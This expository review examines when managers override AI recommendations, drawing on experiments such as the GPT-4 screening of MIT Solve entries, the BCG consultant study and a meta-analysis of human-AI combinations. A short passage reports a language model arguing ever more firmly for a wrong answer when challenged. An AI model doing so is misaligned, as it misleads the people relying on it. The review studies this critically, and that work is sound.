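The error-catching score, which combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their corrections that were justified, was 16% lower for the "AI employee". The "human employee" label did not produce a similar drop, so the cause was not simply that managers check a subordinate's work less carefully than a tool's output. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose organisation has an AI agent called Kevin. People there ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

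The result is fragile. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in such organisations, each label went to only about 60 of those managers. These organisations tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance, although the researchers found no sign that size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the effect. The figures come from a preliminary draft. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup.

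The rise in requests for another review may be partly good, since a manager who has missed errors ought to ask for help, but it also passes the work to someone else. When a further review was free, 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for one, so a company that offers free second reviews can expect almost all managers to want them.

### Which pressures raise, lower or redirect overrides

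| Pressure | Effect on overrides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator sees how often people follow the AI | Raises them | Field experiment with freelancers |
| Blame for overrides that fail | Lowers them | Theory |
| Having to justify a figure to a lender | Lowers them, mainly when nobody states the algorithm's accuracy | Online experiment with lay people |
| Pay for accuracy | Lowers them | Experiment with young adults |
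| Calling the AI an employee | Fewer errors corrected and more referred to others, where AI is already on the chart | Subgroup of managers |
| A working relationship with the person being rated | Shifts them towards low ratings | Experiment with managers |
| Store owners who pay for their own stock | Shifts them downward | Company records |

A company that tracks only its override rate could notice the first five pressures but miss the effect of the store owners, because managers overrode the model about as often for independent stores as for company-owned ones. To detect that effect, the company would have to count upward and downward overrides separately and compare them across the people they affect.

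## How experience with a system changes overriding

A manager who has used a system for a year has seen some of its mistakes and some of her own, which should improve her overrides because she can learn where the system tends to go wrong. In practice, people overreact to single mistakes, they don't see many of the outcomes, and they have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

### After a visible mistake

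In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human. According to the paper, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

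A manager who uses a forecasting algorithm for long will see it make a mistake. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time has an 89% chance of making at least one mistake in ten forecasts. If she stops using algorithms after their first mistake, she will abandon almost all of them, including any that forecast better than she does.

Later studies have produced mixed results. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research, citing two studies in which bad advice reduced reliance on algorithms more than reliance on people, and six in which people relied on an algorithm more after seeing it make accurate predictions. In a field study of store managers, good results did not change their initial attitudes. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a financial-market experiment in which any initial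 aversion to algorithms soon disappeared. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it slightly (discussed below).

In Gill and colleagues' own experiment, 88 participants, mostly students, played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round, they made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept or changed their choice. The table shows how often they rejected advice that contradicted their first choice, depending on what had happened in the previous round.

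| Previous round | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 15.5% | 27.5% | 37.1% |
| Rejected the advice | 79.0% | 79.4% | 58.0% |

The large gap between the two rows arises partly because some players rejected advice much more often than others. But an analysis that compared each player only with herself found a similar pattern, which suggests that players judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves. Players who had followed the advice were more likely to reject it next time after a draw than after a win, while those who had rejected it were equally likely to reject it again after either result and reconsidered only after a loss.

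Players did not learn to use the algorithm's advice more over the 50 rounds. They rejected 49.0% of the advice that contradicted them in the first half and 51.3% in the second. A single round was very weak evidence about the algorithm. Always accepting its advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%, so the player would still usually not win. On average, the half of the players who rejected advice least often did better than their opponents, while the other half did worse. A later section re-analyzes 74 studies to examine whether feedback makes people and AI more accurate together.

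### When some outcomes stay hidden

Loan officers can't find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that hidden outcomes like this can stop a person from ever learning whether a machine is better than she is, even if she has no prejudice against it.

In one model, a decision-maker faces a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. For each one, she forms her own judgement and sees the machine's. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, so the more she believes it is better, the more weight she gives its judgement. If she acts, she finds out whether the machine was right and updates her belief with Bayes' rule. If she doesn't act, she learns nothing and her belief stays the same. Because the stakes are high, she never acts just to test the machine.

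Suppose the manager of the car-parts shop is choosing new products to stock, and 250 of every 1,000 candidates would sell. A product that sells earns four times what a failed one loses, so stocking is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 20%. She uses one of two AI systems but doesn't know which.

| | Share of good products recommended | Share of bad products recommended |
|---|---|---|
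| Better system | 90% | 20% |
| Manager's own judgement | 80% | 30% |
| Worse system | 70% | 40% |

Suppose a manager has the better system and is 80% sure of it, so she stocks whatever it recommends. About six of every ten products sell and four fail. Each success is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, times as likely under the better system, but each failure is twice as likely under the worse one. Ten typical products therefore multiply the odds that she has the better system by 1.29⁶ ÷ 2⁴, or about 0.28, which leaves her only 53% sure. After one more failure she is 36% sure, and she goes back to her own judgement.

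The manager has lost faith in a good system because she doesn't see most of what it does well. It rejects 600 of the 750 bad products, while the worse system would reject only 450. She never stocks the products it rejects, so she doesn't count those rejections in its favour.

Once she relies on her own judgement, she stocks some products that the system advised against. If her mistakes and the system's are unrelated, she will stock 200 such products for every 1,000 candidates, and 180 of them will fail. Those failures restore her faith in the system, so she follows it again until its own visible failures make her lose faith once more. With these figures, the cycle never ends if fewer than about 38% of candidates would sell.

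In lending, managers can make the opposite mistake and trust a system too much, because most applicants repay. Suppose that 90% would repay, a bad loan costs five times as much as refusing a good one, and the system makes worse decisions than the loan officer. If she follows it, borrowers repay about 94% of the loans it approves, so she trusts it more. She never learns that it rejected 30% of the applicants who would have repaid. She may become certain that it is better than she is, although a few early defaults could still lead her to realize that it is worse.

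In the model, only a better machine can leave its user uncertain forever. The special issue's introduction therefore suggests that prolonged uncertainty is a sign of a better machine, and persistent overriding a sign of a worse one. Applying this to real managers would be risky. The model has not been tested on them, and they may also keep overriding a good system because of pay, blame or pressure from colleagues.

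In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan argues that people need to learn from machines constantly, not just selectively. To test the system, the car-parts manager could stock 50 randomly chosen products that it advised against. About two would sell if she had the better system, and about seven if she had the worse one. A bank could similarly approve a few randomly chosen small loans that its system advised against, but it would have to accept some extra defaults.

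### When good advice reduces effort

A system that is usually right gives its user less reason to look for mistakes. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who sees an AI's estimate of the chance that a candidate is good. She can act on the estimate or put in the effort to learn for certain. If that effort offsets a tenth of the value of a right decision, she makes it only when the estimate is between 10% and 90%.

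A better AI gives more estimates close to 0% or 100%, so the manager checks fewer candidates. The figures below come from Dell'Acqua's formulas, assuming that half of the candidates are good.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates she checks | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

In Dell'Acqua's model, improving the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% makes the user's decisions slightly worse. She isn't being careless, because the effort she saves is worth about five times as much to her as the accuracy she gives up. The company loses out only if it values accuracy, relative to her effort, more than she does. The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, which Dell'Acqua notes is a simplification. This assumption makes checking look more valuable than it is in most jobs.

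Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through an online freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and chose whom to interview, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Each recruiter had one of three AI systems or none, and those with AI knew how accurate theirs was. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 résumés but not on the other 32, which provide the main results.

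| | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| AI right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| AI right over 99% of the time | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with an AI that was 75% accurate than with one that was 85% accurate. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins points out that the two groups' interview decisions were about equally accurate. The one-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The only stronger evidence of a difference came from a score that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

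Collins also objects that the descriptions of the AI systems differed in more than accuracy. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". The wording alone might have changed how they behaved. If the company had accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI, its share of correct decisions would have been about ten percentage points higher than the recruiters achieved. The recruiters overrode that AI too often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had stopped paying attention.

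The 53% figure is also puzzling. To override 47% of the recommendations of an AI that was 75% accurate and still be right 75.4% of the time, recruiters would have had to correct about 95% of its mistakes. That seems unlikely for people who were right only 72% of the time without AI.

The result on time holds up better, and Collins is more optimistic about it. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé with the 75% AI than with the 85% one, although they did not click on significantly more information. Those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. So the weaker AI made recruiters take extra time, perhaps because they had to decide whether to believe it, and the better AI doesn't seem to have made them lazy. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 12 seconds longer per résumé than those with no AI in the first half of the main task, and about 8 seconds longer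 in the second half.

### Learning under time pressure

Some workers have to judge an algorithm while customers are waiting. Snyder, Keppler and Leider, in *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, asked participants to recommend jokes to simulated customers, based on how each customer had rated other jokes. Participants earned more for well-liked jokes and for fast service. They could choose a joke themselves or click a button to see an algorithm's choice. In the busiest version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. There were roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

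*Algorithm Reliance* reports that participants used the algorithm more when it was better and when they were busier, but that it made them faster only when both were true. Participants in that group worked especially quickly in later rounds, as they increasingly accepted the algorithm's choice by default. In the other groups, the time spent deciding whether to use the advice seems to have cancelled out much of the time it could have saved.

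The special issue's introduction uses "learning by using" to mean that workers judge an algorithm by using it repeatedly, without explicit feedback on its performance. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), found that the effect of being busy on reliance grew over time, and attributed this to the extra experience participants gained from having more customers. But busy participants also had less time to think, so their growing reliance doesn't prove that they had learned how good the algorithm was. Participants with a worse algorithm made slightly poorer recommendations than those with none, so using it did not fully protect them from its bad advice.

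Experience can also go out of date. Keppler told the University of Michigan that generative AI changes constantly and is often inconsistent, which makes trust hard to build. After an update, a manager may keep overriding a system on certain products out of habit.

### Giving people the right to overrule early

An experiment by researchers at the University of Auckland and the University of Western Australia suggests that staff could be less motivated if they aren't allowed to override a new system until they know it well. HR Dive reports that 161 participants did online tasks designed to resemble workplaces where AI helps to make management decisions. Those who could overrule the AI from the start were more motivated and learned faster, especially if they also had incentive pay.

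Frank Ma, one of the researchers, thinks that participants with both advantages came to better understand how the AI reached its decisions. Another possible reason, based on De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, is that a manager who stocks a product against the system's advice finds out whether the system was right. But better motivation and faster learning don't guarantee that early overrides are good. A company might let new staff overrule the system on small decisions first, where mistakes do little harm.

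### Could managers lose their judgement?

If people learn by checking, an AI that gives them little reason to check may leave them less able to spot its mistakes. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know is fallible, even if a correct explanation follows every answer. According to the theory, a genuine check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it, and the paper describes a test of this idea.

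Lindebaum, Balasubramanian and colleagues argue in the *Academy of Management Review* that managers under intense time pressure may use generative AI as a shortcut, stop asking important questions, and gradually lose "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom they gain from experience, reflection and dealing with people. They call this "epistemic de-skilling". University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises the argument.

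They also describe the opposite process, "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers use AI to challenge their assumptions. They think this is most likely when managers have to justify their decisions, because managers must then work out for themselves the reasons missing from the AI's explanation. The house-valuation experiment described earlier is some evidence against this, since people followed an algorithm more closely when they had to report to a lender. Accountability may encourage reflection only if managers can't justify a decision by saying that the AI recommended it.

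The argument that relying on AI erodes managers' judgement is a theory, not an observed result. If it is right, the damage could be hard to notice, because a falling override rate would look like growing trust in the system. Suppose a manager is right on 75% of new products and the AI on 70%, so she relies on her own judgement. After two years of accepting the AI's answers on most other decisions, she is right on only 65% of new products. She should now follow the AI on those too, and the company's accuracy on them falls from 75% to 70%.

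Testing the theory would require measuring managers' judgement without AI. In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether using machine learning predictions harms the development of skills that people need when they lose access to the system. A similar study could randomly assign managers to work with or without generative AI for several months. Within each group, some would have tight deadlines and some would have to explain their decisions. All would assess comparable cases without AI before and after.

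The theory predicts that judgement would decline most among managers who had both AI and tight deadlines. If judgement declined just as much among managers with tight deadlines but no AI, time pressure would be the more likely cause. The final test should also include some AI recommendations that are wrong for reasons an experienced manager could notice, to show whether managers had become worse at overriding. A survey comparing heavy and light users of AI would be much weaker evidence, because managers with poor judgement may rely on AI more to begin with.

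## Scenario experiments comparing choices made with and without AI

In a scenario study, researchers give everyone the same case, such as a grant application or a share-price chart, and compare the decisions people make with and without AI. The case can be invented or taken from real records. Because the researchers choose it, they can often find out what the right decision was, or at least what a panel of experts would have decided, which a company seldom knows about its own decisions.

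### Why a comparison needs three results

Suppose the manager of the car-parts shop is right on 70% of stocking decisions when she works alone, the AI is right on 80%, and she is right on 76% with the AI's help. A study comparing her decisions with and without AI would report a gain of six points, which supports giving every manager the AI. A study comparing her aided decisions with the AI's own would report a loss of four points, which supports taking managers out of the process. Both reports would be accurate, but only a study with all three results would show that the AI improves her decisions and that she still does worse than the AI alone, which is augmentation without synergy.

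The recruiter experiment in the previous section measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. Many scenario studies lack the AI-alone result, although it is easy to obtain when the AI gives a fixed recommendation on each case. Chatbots are harder to score, because two managers who phrase a question differently can get different answers.

The researchers also decide how often the AI is wrong, which can reverse the result even when managers are equally good at spotting its mistakes. Suppose managers facing yes-or-no decisions reject 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If the AI is right in 75% of cases, the managers' final accuracy is 77.5%, so they improve on it. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, their final accuracy is 87.5%, and the company would do better without their overrides.

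### Screening health projects with GPT-4

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people make 3,002 screening decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. The researchers picked these at random from 531 entries to a 2024 health challenge at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises.

Of the 228 screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, most of them business undergraduates. Press reports such as Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describe the whole group as experienced evaluators, a description that fits fewer than a third of them.

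Screeners passed or failed each entry on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the project had at least a prototype. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4, a model from 2023, judged every entry on each criterion and recommended passing 20 of the 48.

Each screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or GPT-4's recommendation with its written reasons, which ran to about 200 words per criterion. Screeners in every condition could open an AI-written summary of the entry, so even those without a recommendation had a little help from AI. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's.

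| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Entries GPT-4 would fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The first column shows how often people agreed with GPT-4 without seeing its answer. They disagreed on 46% of decisions. Showing them the recommendation alone reduced that to 27%, which removed about four in ten disagreements on average. Adding written reasons reduced the override rate only to 25%, and all of that further reduction was on entries GPT-4 recommended failing.

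The recommendations also made screeners stricter. The figures in the table imply that screeners passed about 69% of entries without a recommendation, 60% with one, and 57% when it came with written reasons. GPT-4 would have passed 42%.

When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. On factual criteria, seeing the reasons made no significant difference. The pattern was similar for people with and without ties to MIT Solve, so familiarity with the competition did not seem to protect screeners from being swayed by the reasons.

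### Did the written reasons lead to better decisions?

The researchers judged the quality of the screeners' decisions by comparing them with experts' more thorough ratings of the same entries. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues reported that both groups of screeners with AI did better than those without it, and that written reasons raised compliance without raising decision quality.

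The newest account, in the abstract of a November 2026 talk by Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, at TECHNIS, a research group on innovation, is less favourable to written reasons. There, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. In both accounts, adding reasons did not improve the quality of decisions. The accounts differ on whether AI with written reasons was still better than no AI, and the later analysis deserves more weight.

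The main problem was with good projects that GPT-4 wrongly recommended rejecting. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Ayoubi says screeners overrode 80% of these recommendations when they saw only the recommendation, but 40% when they also saw the reasons. Showing the written reasons therefore halved the rate at which screeners corrected these mistakes.

That drop probably depends on very few projects. Across the 28 entries GPT-4 recommended failing, written reasons lowered the override rate by only about five points. If they lowered it by 40 points for wrong recommendations and did not raise it for right ones, then at most about one in eight of the recommendations, or three or four projects, can have been wrong. Around 21 people screened each project in each condition, which is enough to show that the reasons for failing those projects were persuasive. But so few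 projects are much weaker evidence that GPT-4's reasons would be equally persuasive about others.

The reasons may still have prevented some of the opposite mistakes. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that they reduced the number of weak projects that screeners passed. Whether that makes up for the good projects lost depends on how much harm each mistake does. A weak project that passes the first round takes up some of a judge's time, but a good project that fails is out of the competition. In fraud checks, where missing a bad case usually does more harm than flagging a good one, the same effect might be worth having.

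Time pressure may also have made the reasons more influential. A countdown gave screeners two and a half minutes per entry, but GPT-4's reasons on five criteria came to about 1,000 words. At an ordinary reading speed, that is too much to read in the time allowed, let alone compare with the application. Managers with more time for each decision might respond differently.

### When explanations help people override

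The loan evaluators described earlier made better overrides when they could see the signals behind an algorithm's recommendation, but Lane and colleagues' screeners made worse ones when they could read GPT-4's reasons. An evaluator can compare each signal with the file, and the signals can contradict the recommendation. GPT-4 wrote its reasons and its verdict in the same response, so the reasons were an argument for the verdict, not a record of how the model had reached it. Such an argument will usually agree with the recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong.

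A written reason can still be useful if it includes a fact the screener can check. A screener told that "the team has no working prototype" can look in the application and may find that the team does have one. She can't look up whether "the proposal lacks the quality an outside reviewer would expect." This would explain why the reasons swayed screeners on matters of opinion but not on factual criteria. Lane and colleagues also found that screeners who clicked around the application more were more likely to override GPT-4 on factual criteria, especially when they had its reasons. But clicking may not have caused the overrides, since people who already doubted a recommendation had more cause to look.

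SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes another set of experiments with similar but statistically weaker results. In these studies, by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch, people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first presented this as a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they posted a retitled revision reporting that the differences among their four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055) and that no single kind worked best everywhere. SmarterArticles concludes that explanations reliably make people more confident, but that their effect on accuracy depends on whether people can check them.

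Explanations can also increase overrides when they reveal something people object to. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who received an AI's predictions of default risk. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being non-White or female, participants overrode its profit-maximising recommendations more often. These overrides lose the bank money, but a lender who refuses to discriminate is disagreeing about what the decision should take into account, not misjudging the risk.

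In another experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these would have helped them use their private information. For example, a manager who knows that a borrower has just lost a large customer needs to know whether the AI's recommendation already takes this into account, and she can use an explanation to find out. If a company asked its managers whether they wanted explanations, some of those who would benefit might therefore say no.

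### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, *Harvard Business Review*, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and forecast the price a month later. Half of them could then consult ChatGPT, while the other half discussed the share with their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

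The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The first forecasts show how people did alone, and the ChatGPT group's second forecasts show how people did with AI. The study has no result for AI alone, and no group that reconsidered without help, so it can't show how much of the change came from having a second try.

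The gap between the two groups reflects the effects of both ChatGPT and peer discussion. Talking to colleagues can by itself make forecasts more cautious, because people hear objections they had not thought of. If peer discussion improves forecasts and ChatGPT leaves them unchanged, executives with ChatGPT will do worse than executives with peers. The fall in accuracy from the first forecast to the second is therefore better evidence than the gap between the groups that ChatGPT made forecasts worse.

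Even that evidence is weak, because the forecasts of nearly 300 people were all judged against a single outcome, one share's performance over one month. A surprise announcement from Nvidia would have made all the optimists look right or all of them look wrong. Suppose one group expects a rise of 6% and the other a rise of 2%. The optimists will be closer whenever the share rises by more than 4%. For a share whose monthly returns average 1% with a standard deviation of 14%, that happens in about four months out of ten. The same experiment in another month could easily have favoured ChatGPT.

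The changes in optimism and confidence are firmer findings, since the researchers could measure them before anyone knew the later price. They may still be partly specific to Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the researchers chose the company because its share price had risen so much. A chatbot that mostly repeats the reasons for past growth will make people optimistic about a share like that, but it might make them pessimistic about one that had fallen for a year.

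### The 2023 experiment with consultants

The best-known scenario experiment with business professionals is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) realistic work tasks, which some did with GPT-4 and others without AI.

About half of the consultants did tasks that involved inventing and launching a new product, and graders rated the work of those with GPT-4 about 40% higher in quality than the work of those without it. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which part of a company to invest in. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to give a wrong but convincing answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, about 19 percentage points more than those with AI.

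This experiment compared people working alone with people who had access to AI. For the investment task, the researchers chose a problem they knew GPT-4 would generally get wrong on its own. If GPT-4 helped no one on that task, it caused about 19% of the consultants who had access to it to answer incorrectly, which is 23% of those who would have been right alone. About two-thirds of the consultants with access still answered correctly, and most of those who did must have overridden GPT-4 or never relied on it.

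The same tool greatly improved consultants' work on one set of tasks and made their answers worse on another. That contrast is the more lasting result, because the study does not show which tasks a company should give to AI today. Current models are far better than GPT-4 was at reading a spreadsheet alongside interview notes, and most would probably get the investment task right. The researchers chose the tasks to produce this contrast, so the 40% and the 23% do not measure how often each situation arises at work.

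MIT Sloan reports on a later study of AI use among BCG employees, in which a language model produced stronger defenses of its original answer the harder people challenged it, even when the answer was wrong. The study observed only people using AI, with no comparison group working without it. It suggests that questioning the model is a poor way for consultants who suspect a mistake to decide whether to override it. The spreadsheet is better evidence because it doesn't change when they challenge it.

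### What managers trust and what they prefer

Other scenario studies with managers measure opinions instead of results. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave senior executives a scenario about investing in research and development, with advice from either an AI system or a human adviser. The executives thought more highly of the decision process when the advice came from the AI.

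Keding and Meissner describe this as a risk of over-reliance. The study compared executives advised by AI with executives advised by a human, with no results for executives alone or AI alone. Executives who trust an AI system more than a human adviser are over-reliant only if the system is no better than the adviser, and the study can't establish that because the investment had no known outcome. The experiment does show that a label can affect how executives feel about a decision, as it did for the people in an earlier section who guessed weights from a photograph.

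Haesevoets and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, asked managers how much say people and machines should have. Managers did not want to exclude machines, but they preferred about 70% human input and 30% machine input. The study measured these preferences but not whether anyone decided well, so it has none of the three results.

If 70 and 30 are read as the weights on the manager's forecast and the machine's, they would suit only a manager who forecasts much better than the machine. If their errors are unrelated, 70% is the best weight on her own forecast when the variance of her errors is three-sevenths of the machine's. If the two forecast equally well, a 70–30 split raises the expected squared error by 16% over an even split, which is a small loss. If the variance of the machine's errors is a third of hers, the 70–30 split gives an expected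 squared error 56% higher than the machine's forecast alone.

In practice, people move 39% of the way towards advice on average, which is close to the preferred 30%, so managers may have been describing their habits. They may also have considered things that a forecast leaves out, such as who takes responsibility when a decision goes wrong, which could justify a larger human share even where the machine is more accurate.

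### Experts working with a 2026 AI agent

Newer AI agents do most of an analysis themselves, so a person may face many small recommendations before the main one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data. Each specialist analysed a fictional case with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to expand or end a policy.

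The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists didn't know about the coin toss.

The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time and overrode it 14% of the time. The experiment had no group without AI, but a coin flip decided which option the agent recommended, which provides a partial baseline. Specialists who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time, so the excess over 50% must be due to its influence. Because both options were reasonable, an override was neither productive nor a mistake, and the design can't show whether the agent made the analysis better or worse.

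The agent's position on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But its positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A director who reviewed only the final recommendation would miss the agent's influence, which came earlier, on questions such as which data to compare.

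Asking the specialists would not have revealed this influence either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. If a company asks its managers to record why they followed a recommendation, they may repeat the AI's reasons.

### What scenarios leave out

Nobody in these experiments lost a job, a customer or a bonus of any size over a bad decision. MIT Solve's outside judges and staff received $15 to $20 for their time, and the undergraduates received course credit. Higher stakes could make people check more carefully, but they can also change what people want to know. Chan's lenders asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations when their own bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, a pattern that would not have shown up in a scenario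 without bonuses. They seem to have preferred not to learn that a profitable recommendation was discriminatory, and they avoided the explanations less when these were described as purely financial.

Private information is harder to reproduce. In most scenarios the participant and the AI work from the same file, which removes the main argument for letting a manager decide. If participants then don't improve on the AI's recommendations, it may be because they had no extra information to use. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) addresses this with invented private information. In that experiment, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers with help from a language model. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the fit score represented what an interviewer learns in person.

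The researchers gave the private score, fit, the most weight of the three. Each extra point multiplied the odds that a candidate was a good hire by about 2.7 for education, 3.3 for experience and 4.5 for fit. Two extra points for fit could turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of better than 2 to 1, which should be enough to overturn many recommendations. As the title states, showing participants the AI's reasoning made them trust it more and use their own knowledge less. Managers might be less likely to disregard real private information, because a manager who has met a candidate remembers more than a number. But that information can also be less reliable than a score the researchers used to determine who was a good hire.

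Most participants also use the AI only briefly. The MIT Solve screeners judged 10 to 30 entries in a session of 60 to 90 minutes, and the executives asked ChatGPT about a single share. One session can't show whether a manager who sees hundreds of recommendations a year will learn that the system is poor at judging new products, or will get used to approving whatever it suggests.

In most scenario experiments, people decide alone, while managers often decide with others. *Too Late to Prune*, an October 2026 experiment, instead had teams spend about 15 minutes searching for creative ideas and another 15 choosing among them. Some teams had AI while searching, some while choosing, some throughout, and some not at all. This design can compare teams with and without AI, and can separate the effect of AI that suggests options from the effect of AI that helps to pick one.

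MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry separately and meet if they disagree, so one can catch the other's mistake unless both make it. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly recommends failing a good project, and each screener overrides it at the rate Ayoubi gives. The chance that both follow the recommendation and the project fails without discussion is 4% if they see only the recommendation and 36% if they also see written reasons. This calculation assumes the two decisions are independent. If the same reasons persuade both screeners, the chance is higher.

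## What the pooled experiments show about people working with AI

The choice of task and the accuracy of the AI can decide the result of a single experiment, and a meta-analysis partly evens out their effects. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported results for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Many experiments tested several designs or used several measures, so the 106 produced 370 comparisons.

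In the pooled experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

### How large the differences are

Some experiments measured accuracy, and others measured speed or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much individual scores typically vary:

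*g* = (average with AI − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A small correction then adjusts *g* for experiments with few participants. If managers with AI make 76% of stocking decisions correctly, the AI alone makes 80% correctly, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then *g* is −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be a loss of 2.3 points and a gain of 6.4. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because journals appear to have favoured studies in which AI helped.

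| | Comparisons | Against the better of the two alone | Against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The 0.19 for creating content could be due to chance, but the gap between it and the figure for decisions probably isn't. Overrides belong in the decision row, which includes estimates of quantities. In the 24 comparisons where people gave a number, the loss was much larger, at −0.81. People in the demand-forecasting experiments averaged their own forecasts with better ones, which would produce a loss like this, but the pooled data can't show whether that was the cause.

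The overall −0.23 depends on how often the AI was stronger than the people, which was in about two-thirds of the comparisons. If it had been stronger in half of them, the overall figure would be about −0.04, the simple average of the last two rows.

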